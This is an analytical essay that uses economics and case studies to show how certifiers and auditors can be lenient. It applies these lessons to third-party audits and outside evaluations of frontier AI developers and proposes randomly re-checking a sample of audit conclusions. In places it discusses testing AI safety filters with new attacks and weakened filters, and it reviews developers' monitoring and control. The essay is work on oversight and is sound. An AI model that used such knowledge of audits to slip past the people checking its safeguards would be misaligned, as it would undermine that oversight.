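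The certifier profits from revealing all of these beliefs but limits testing. Better tests for weak sellers would tempt strong sellers to pose as weak, because a strong seller expects to do well on a test and would pay the lower price. To prevent this, the certifier would have to let strong sellers keep more of their earnings. In the paper's main worked example, the certifier makes the most money by providing no test results. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to test more. That conclusion fits AI audits, whose most useful findings are often ones the developer did not expect. However, AI auditors are not monopolists, and their customers rarely see what other options the auditor offered.

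### When a plain pass informs more than a score

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed in *Coarse Grades* that when certification is voluntary, publishing exact scores can leave readers with less information than publishing only a pass. A mediocre seller may not want to pay for a mediocre score, but may well apply if everyone who passes gets the same label.

In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each seller gets a payoff equal to the quality buyers expect. Suppose applying costs 0.4. The certifier tries to inform buyers as well as it can by minimising the average squared gap between true quality and buyers' estimates.

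| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Sellers above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| A pass for quality above 0.5 | Sellers above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| A pass between 0.4 and 0.8, and exact scores above that ("honours") | Sellers above 0.4 | 0.011 |

If certificates report exact scores, a seller of quality 0.8 receives 0.8 and pays 0.4 for the certificate, which leaves 0.4. It would also get 0.4 without a certificate, because buyers would assume it had the average quality of the sellers who don't apply. Any seller below 0.8 would lose money by applying. If certificates report only a pass, buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from sellers who pass and 0.25 from the rest. The gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.4, so every seller who can pass applies.

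Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best choice in their model is always either a plain pass or honours, never exact scores for everyone. But a plain pass can be worse than exact scores. If applying cost only 0.1, exact scores would leave an error of less than 0.001, compared with 0.021 for a plain pass.

Every applicant in the plain-pass example passes because sellers who would fail know it and avoid the cost by not applying. A certificate can therefore be informative even when the pass rate is 100%. If the 30 unsound AI developers had stayed away and the strict auditor had passed all 70 applicants, customers could have identified every sound developer by its certificate. Readers therefore need to know how many developers could have applied but did not.

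The argument for hiding scores applies only if developers can opt out. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found detailed grades in five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, but in all five mandatory ones. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, but the pattern fits the argument. Certifiers that use the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 standard might still need to keep results vague to attract applicants, but auditors in Illinois will not, because their audits will be mandatory.

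The model has two other limits that matter for AI audits. In an earlier version of *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) note that it takes quality as fixed, so it does not cover incentives to improve. They also caution against using it where one bad attribute is enough for a fail, as in tests for hazardous chemicals. An AI audit is much like those tests if a single open High finding leads to an unfavourable conclusion.

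Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a related result for sellers who do not know their own quality until someone tests it. A profit-seeking certifier chooses a precise test and a high fee, so only some sellers buy certification. A regulator could give the market more information with a less precise test, because the certifier would then charge less and more sellers would buy. They cite ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for efficient appliances, which covers 96% of the American dishwasher market.

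A label on 96% of dishwashers, however, can carry at most 0.24 bits of information, so a label eventually stops helping buyers choose as more products earn it. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally considers changing the ENERGY STAR requirements for a category when labeled products reach half the market, which is also the point at which a simple label can carry the most information. The agency weighs other factors too, and a label can spread well past that threshold, as it has with dishwashers.

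Raising the standard makes sense for a label meant to pick out the most efficient appliances. It would be a mistake for a safety minimum, because the auditor would have to refuse certificates to developers with adequate safeguards just to keep the pass rate down. If customers need help choosing between sound developers, an auditor can add a grade above the minimum, as in the honours scheme.

### Competing certifiers and grade inflation

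Credit ratings are a well-known counterexample to Lizzeri's finding that competition can bring out the truth. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled a market where some investors take ratings at face value, and where rating agencies show a company its proposed rating and get paid only if the company agrees to publish it. A second agency could in principle give investors more information, but it also lets the company shop for the better rating, and in many cases the market works worse with two agencies than with one.

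Shopping for auditors weakens a certificate even if no auditor becomes more lenient. Suppose every auditor passes all 70 sound developers in the group of 100 and mistakenly passes 20% of the 30 unsound ones. If each developer uses one auditor, 6 unsound developers pass, and 92% of certified developers are sound. If each can try three auditors who make independent mistakes, and publish only a pass, about 15 unsound developers pass (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), and the sound share falls to 83%.

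The two models differ partly because Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a rule about what they will reveal, while the rating agencies can inflate a rating and risk only their reputation. AI auditing in 2026 looks closer to the credit-rating model, because it lacks agreed criteria and most customers cannot check an auditor's verdict themselves.

Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors trust the ratings and the agencies are less likely to be caught. They recommend that companies pay before they see the rating, that every rating become public, and that someone oversee the agencies' methods. The first measure resembles the Illinois rule that an auditor's payment may not depend on the result. In the model, upfront payment removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but companies can still shop for the best rating unless they also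 have to disclose every rating. Upfront payment may also give agencies less reason to do careful work, so their methods need oversight.

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) offers a serious argument against publishing failed attempts. It models sellers who can try a demanding certifier and, if rejected, go to an easier one. In the model, a law that forces certifiers to reveal rejections benefits sellers as a group but leaves buyers knowing less about quality. A likely reason is that some sellers who fear a public rejection never try the demanding certifier, so buyers do not find out which of them would have passed.

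An AI developer might likewise choose an easy auditor to avoid a public failure. The certifiers in this model make no mistakes and follow their announced rules, so hiding rejections never conceals a bad auditor, as it could in AI. At least where audits are voluntary, auditors can reduce the fear of rejection by publishing the number of failures and withdrawals without naming developers that hold no certificate.

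Grade inflation at universities is a more hopeful comparison. *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) models schools that compete to place their graduates with employers and choose how generously to grade. The schools give top grades to some weaker students, so employers learn less from a transcript and rely more on the school's reputation, which gives schools more reason to invest in teaching. Inflated grades would simply do harm if teaching quality were fixed, but when schools can improve it, employers may end up with better graduates even though the grades are less useful.

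The comparison does not excuse a lenient AI auditor. A school both teaches and grades, so a better reputation rewards it for better teaching, whereas an outside auditor does not build the model. Employers can also judge a school partly by its past graduates, but outsiders have few ways to judge a developer's safeguards without an audit.

### First-visit results at American hospitals

Figures are available for both the first visit and the final result in US surgical accreditation. A study by the American College of Surgeons (2025) covers 833 site visits between 2017 and 2023 in seven of its programmes, including those for trauma, breast cancer and children's surgery. On each visit, outside reviewers check the hospital against the programme's standards.

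| Result | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| Passed after the first visit | 509 (61%) |
| Did not pass, and could be re-evaluated during the study | 267 |
| – of these, later passed | 214 |
| – of these, withdrew | 40 |
| – of these, did not pass the second time | 13 |
| Did not pass, and could not be re-evaluated during the study | 57 |

The same data give several accurate pass rates, depending on which hospitals are counted. The 723 hospitals that passed were 98% of the 736 that completed the process, 93% of the 776 that completed it or withdrew, and 87% of all 833. At the first visit, 39% of hospitals had failed, but someone who saw only the 98% might think the process was a formality. Each first-visit verdict carried at most 0.96 bits of information, compared with 0.13 bits for each final verdict among hospitals that completed the process.

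Hospitals most often fell short on staffing and on protocols for patient care. First-visit pass rates ranged from 31% in the rectal cancer and children's surgery programmes to 86% in the weight-loss surgery programme. Differences in how strict the standards were, or in which hospitals applied, could explain this range.

The American College of Surgeons concludes that accreditation helps create quality as well as recognise it. The study's numbers resemble the strict auditor's, but they would look the same if reviewers had accepted superficial corrections at the second visit. The researchers were from the organisation that runs the programmes, and they left for future work whether accreditation affects survival and complications and whether hospitals keep meeting the standards. The study does establish that a final pass rate near 100% can follow a first round that many applicants failed.

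### What to publish beside a certificate

An auditor or certifier should publish four sets of figures with its pass rate:

- **First-visit results:** how many developers passed before they had a chance to correct anything.
- **Withdrawals:** how many left before a final verdict, and at what stage. Leaving out the 40 hospitals that withdrew raises the second-attempt success rate from 80% to 94%.
- **Findings by grade:** how many Critical, High, Moderate and Low findings the auditor made at the first visit, including those that developers later corrected.
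- **Time to closure:** how long developers took to correct findings of each grade, and how many remain open.

For the two auditors who each passed 98 of 100 developers, the figures might look like this:

| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first visit | 98 | 70 |
| Passed after correction | 0 | 28 |
| Withdrew | 0 | 1 |
| Refused a certificate | 2 | 1 |
| Critical and High findings at the first visit | 2 | 39 |
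| Median time to close a High finding | None closed | 26 days |

An auditor that finds only two serious problems may be lenient, or its clients may have been better. If another auditor finds 39 among similar developers, someone should check why the first found so few.

Individual certificates can also be more informative if the strict auditor marks each one with the first-visit result. Customers can then sort the developers into 70 that passed immediately, 28 that passed after correction and two without a certificate. This three-way result can carry up to 0.99 bits of information, about seven times as much as the final verdict alone. A first-visit failure may help customers judge how likely the problem is to return, as problems often did in nursing homes, though it doesn't mean that the developer is unsound now.

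Auditors and developers could still make these figures look better than they should. A lenient auditor could fail 28 developers at the first visit and then accept a written promise from each as a correction. If all 28 findings closed within two days, readers would have reason to be suspicious, although some repairs are quick. The auditor should also state how many corrections it retested on new cases.

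A developer could also pay for a private rehearsal and then pass the official first visit easily. Credit rating agencies have sold companies this kind of advance assessment. Banning rehearsals would be unwise because they may lead developers to fix real problems. But the auditor should disclose any rehearsals it carried out and include the findings in its figures.

Pass rates are of little use for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If each of the six companies that signed the September accord independently had a 70% chance of being sound, a perfectly strict auditor would still pass all six at the first visit about 12% of the time. A 100% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of leniency, and readers need each developer's history.

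## Testing whether passes are deserved

First-visit results, withdrawals and closure times can raise suspicions about an auditor, but the auditor supplies all these figures, and an auditor who overlooks problems will report few of them. To test the passes directly, someone with no stake in the result can reinspect a random sample of them. Federal inspectors do something similar when they revisit nursing homes, and they have found harm that state inspectors missed.

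### Estimating the share of false passes

Suppose a certifier has issued 1,000 certificates. An outside team picks 100 at random, reinspects those companies and finds that 12 do not meet the standard. The best estimate is that 12% of all the certificates, or about 120, are false passes. Because the sample is only 100, the true share could be from about 7% to 20%.

The team has to choose randomly which audits to repeat. A team that went only to companies with many complaints would probably find more false passes, but it could not apply the result to the other certificates. The certifier should also make its decisions before it learns which audits the team will repeat, because otherwise it could take extra care over those.

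Customers want to know what share of certificates are false. A regulator may care more about what share of unsound companies pass. If the certifier refused 50 companies, all of them rightly, then 170 unsound companies applied and 120 of them (71%) passed. If it rightly refused 500, then 620 applied and 19% passed. In both cases, 12% of certificates are false. To find out whether the refusals were right, the team has to repeat some of the audits that ended in refusal too.

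The number of repeat inspections depends on what the team wants to establish. These figures assume 95% confidence and a large number of certificates:

| Aim | Repeat inspections needed |
|---|---|
| Show that false passes are below 10% | 29, with no false pass among them |
| Show that they are below 5% | 59, with none |
| Show that they are below 1% | 299, with none |
| Estimate a share of about 10% to within 5 percentage points | 139 |
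| Estimate the same share to within 3 percentage points | 385 |

Exposing a bad auditor takes far fewer repeat audits. For the lenient auditor who passed 98 developers, 28 of them wrongly, repeating ten of those audits at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false pass.

The second team makes mistakes as well. If it detects a share d of the unsound companies and wrongly faults a share w of the sound ones, and it faults a share a of its sample, then the true share of false passes is

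q = (a − w) / (d − w).

Suppose the team faulted 12% of its sample, but detects only 70% of unsound companies and wrongly faults 2% of sound ones. The true share of unsound companies is then (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 15%. To measure the detection and wrongful-fault rates, whoever runs the programme can slip in cases with a known answer. In AI, these could be one model with a deliberately weakened filter and another whose filter several teams have already tried and failed to break.

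### Second inspections of American hospitals

A US hospital must meet federal health and safety requirements before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay it. Most hospitals show that they meet them through a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and the rest through a state inspection. State agencies also re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals for CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS calls these re-inspections validation surveys.

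In 2004, GAO compared the Joint Commission's accreditation results with those of state agencies for 500 hospitals that the agencies had re-inspected in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals (31%). At 123 of those 157 (78%), the Joint Commission had not found any. About a quarter of the 500 hospitals therefore had a serious problem that the Joint Commission had missed or that had arisen since its visit. GAO's comparison does not distinguish between these cases, and the Joint Commission has since changed its methods.

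The accreditor also rarely withdrew its approval once a problem was known. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk* summarises a Wall Street Journal review of inspection reports from 2014 to 2016. About 350 accredited hospitals violated Medicare requirements in 2014, and the Joint Commission revoked the accreditation of 1% of them. More than 30 kept their accreditation although CMS had judged that their violations had caused, or were likely to cause, serious injury or death.

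The Joint Commission's chief executive, Mark Chassin, replied that the commission aims to prevent incidents and help hospitals improve more than to penalise them. That policy is reasonable if the hospitals improve, and a low revocation rate alone cannot show that they didn't. But about a third of the 350 had further violations in the period. CMS had proposed making accreditors publish their inspection reports, which would have let outsiders follow each case, but it dropped the idea in 2017. The commission had argued that publication would raise costs and make patients less safe.

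#### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

Another way to test a certificate is to see whether the organisations that hold it do better. In a 2018 paper in *The BMJ*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over.

| Result within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
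|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The death rates come from Healthcare Dive and the readmission rates from Crist, who adds that patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in medical deaths would be statistically significant by the usual test, but not by the stricter one the researchers had chosen in advance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

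In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, the surgeon Pellegrini (2019) objected that the accredited and state-inspected hospitals are too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none were major teaching hospitals, which treat the sickest patients. The accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals. The researchers adjusted for risk, but their billing data did not record how ill each patient was. Four of the six operations are also rare in small hospitals, so the surgical comparison rests mostly on hip replacements.

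This criticism is sound, so the study probably understates how well accredited hospitals do. But Pellegrini then applies the small differences to more than three million patients and credits accredited hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths. If the groups are too different to compare, the differences between them cannot support that figure either.

Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five found none and no study found harm overall. The comparisons that found lower death rates came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared hospitals by how well they complied with a scheme's standards. Such comparisons are evidence that the standards matter, but not that accreditors apply them strictly.

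The *BMJ* study also cannot show what would happen without either private accreditation or public inspection, because every hospital in it had been inspected. A similar study of AI developers would face the same difficulty as the hospital comparison, because developers that seek a certificate may differ from those that don't. Large, careful developers may be the first to seek one, and they may also have the most capable models and attract the most determined attackers. Repeating the audits avoids this problem because it compares two judgements of the same developer.

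### The Gujarat experiment

Repeat inspections can also show how to make auditors more honest. The best evidence comes from a second experiment in Gujarat, where the state requires some polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, as AI developers do now.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system:

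- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements shortly afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its auditors' reports were. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants had a false pass, which is at least 56% of the 93 that the auditors reported as compliant. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

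Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay them. Incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain the false reports. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements produced most of the effect. An AI regulator that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect. Pollution is also easier to check than most AI safety claims, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, while two teams that attack the same AI safety filter may get different results because one is more skilled. But in both settings, auditors have the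 same incentive to be lenient when the client chooses and pays them.

### Scores that stop just inside the limit

The cluster of readings just below Gujarat's limit suggests a check that needs no second visit. If auditors publish scores, anyone can look for more results than expected just on the good side of a boundary.

Restaurant inspection scores show the pattern. In New York City, inspectors give points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 or fewer gets an A. Many more restaurants score 12 or 13 than 14 or 15. In Los Angeles, where inspectors deduct points from 100 and an A starts at 90, scores bunch at 90 and just above.

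If, for example, 180 restaurants score 13 and 60 score 14, when a smooth distribution would put about 120 at each, then the bunch at 13 includes roughly 60 restaurants that something moved across the line. Inspectors may have overlooked a last violation to spare the owner a B. Owners may have learned exactly how clean a kitchen has to be, or had points removed on appeal. Only a repeat inspection can distinguish these explanations, so bunching is best used to decide where to send the second team.

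An AI auditor should expect the same at the pass mark for a retest.

It is also uncertain whether the grades protect diners. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined this with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Using the same method, they also found an "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The later paper is more convincing, although it leaves open whether grading has a smaller benefit.

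### New York City's bias audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has very low ratios can still comply by publishing them.

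*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and found only 18 reports. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with bad results therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

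New York City's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a report published in December 2025. These violations are only potential, and a company may account for more than one, so they do not give a rate of false passes. But the gap between one and 17 is too wide to be explained by borderline cases.

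The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two about such tools in two years. Rejected candidates usually cannot tell that software made the decision, let alone that nobody audited it. Complaints are even worse for judging whether AI safeguards work, because someone who gets past a filter will not report it.

### Certificates for AI management systems

Accreditation bodies approve the organizations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. They also review these certifiers' files and send assessors to watch some of their audits. Auditors who know they are being watched have a strong reason to be thorough, so these visits are better evidence of whether they can do the work properly than of whether they usually do.

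ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, requires a certifier to tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid. It does not require the certifier to publish how many applicants it refused or how many gave up before a decision. A customer can therefore confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates, but cannot tell from that how hard the certificates are to get.

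### Who pays for the evaluation of frontier models

Developers run most of the tests they cite when they release their most capable models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the developers ran 68%. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' reports, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplies much of the remaining funding.

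These figures give every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a brief internal test or a months-long outside one. They also cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers should test their own models heavily, but there is too little outside evaluation to check much of that work, and evaluators who share a funder may overlook the same problems it does.

Anthropic has acknowledged the conflict of interest. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company announced in September 2026 that it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. By then it was also working with METR and SecureBio.

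METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment that ended in late October, but it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Free use of the models is a much weaker tie than a fee, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access the next year.

The prospect of being bought by a client can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but an assessor that a client might buy risks losing the sale as well as its fee if it writes a harsh report.

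Government evaluators avoid these ties but have others, and developers can refuse to let them test models. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models.

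The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government that wants its country's companies to win a race, or is in a dispute with one of them, also has a stake in the result.

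### Who decides what evaluators publish

A second inspection is of little use to outsiders if the developer can suppress the result. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication.

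The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would have serious drawbacks, since it would stop the same person from comparing two developers' safeguards and would use up a very small pool of experts.

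Both companies disputed parts of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

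Anthropic's exception for new firms is a weakness. A new evaluator has no record for readers to judge it by, so they especially need to know that its report is independent. A right of approval can also distort the public record even if no report is changed. Suppose ten new firms write reports, four of them unfavourable, and a developer withholds approval from three of the four. Readers then see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable, and conclude that problems are rare. The developer could avoid suspicion of such filtering by publishing the number of reports it declined to approve.

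Removing confidential details is easier to defend, but it can take out much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

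METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument is missing evidence, but not whether that evidence would support it.

A developer's comments can also affect a report without any redaction. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report on their summer investigation of OpenAI's agents after OpenAI commented on it, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They disclosed this and stated that, apart from cuts they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Some of the changes probably improved the report. But when a report has no severity grades, readers judge severity largely from emphasis and tone, so a developer that can soften them can make a High finding read like a Moderate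 one. If the evaluator fixes a grade before the developer sees the draft, and publishes any later change with the reason, readers can tell whether this has happened.

Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with a developer in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, and Anthropic let it publish the review. This is only one case, and Anthropic invited the review, so it cannot show how often a second look would overturn a developer's or an auditor's conclusion.

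### Repeating conclusions instead of whole audits

The sample sizes above assume hundreds of certificates, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Even if there were enough developers, 59 repeats of the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost roughly $18 million to $35 million.

Sampling the conclusions within audits is cheaper. Suppose six developers each make 40 promises in their safety frameworks, and their auditors reach a positive conclusion on 200 of the 240. A second team picks 60 of those 200 conclusions at random and repeats the work behind each one, for example by running new attacks on a filter or checking a different month of monitoring alerts. If the team overturns six, an estimated 10% of the passes are false, with a range of roughly 5% to 20%.

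That range is too narrow if the errors come in groups. One auditor who never tests long conversations could be wrong about every filter at a developer, so six errors at one developer call for a different remedy than one error at each of six developers. The programme should publish the results by auditor as well as in total. A simple random sample might include only two or three conclusions about safeguards against mass harm, so the programme should also sample extra ones and either count them separately or weight them so that they do not distort the overall estimate.

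When the two teams disagree, either could be wrong, so a person from neither team should review both sets of evidence and decide, without knowing which came first. The second team should earn the same fee whether it confirms or overturns a conclusion. Otherwise it will have a stake in the result, as auditors in Gujarat did when the plants they audited paid them.

A levy on all the developers could fund the second team, and a separate body could choose it, so that no developer picks or pays its own checker. This would also ease the conflict over secrets, because the team has to see the evidence that a developer redacted but can report that it confirmed 54 of 60 conclusions without revealing any of that evidence. The developers would have to agree in advance to give the team access and to let the programme publish that count without their approval.
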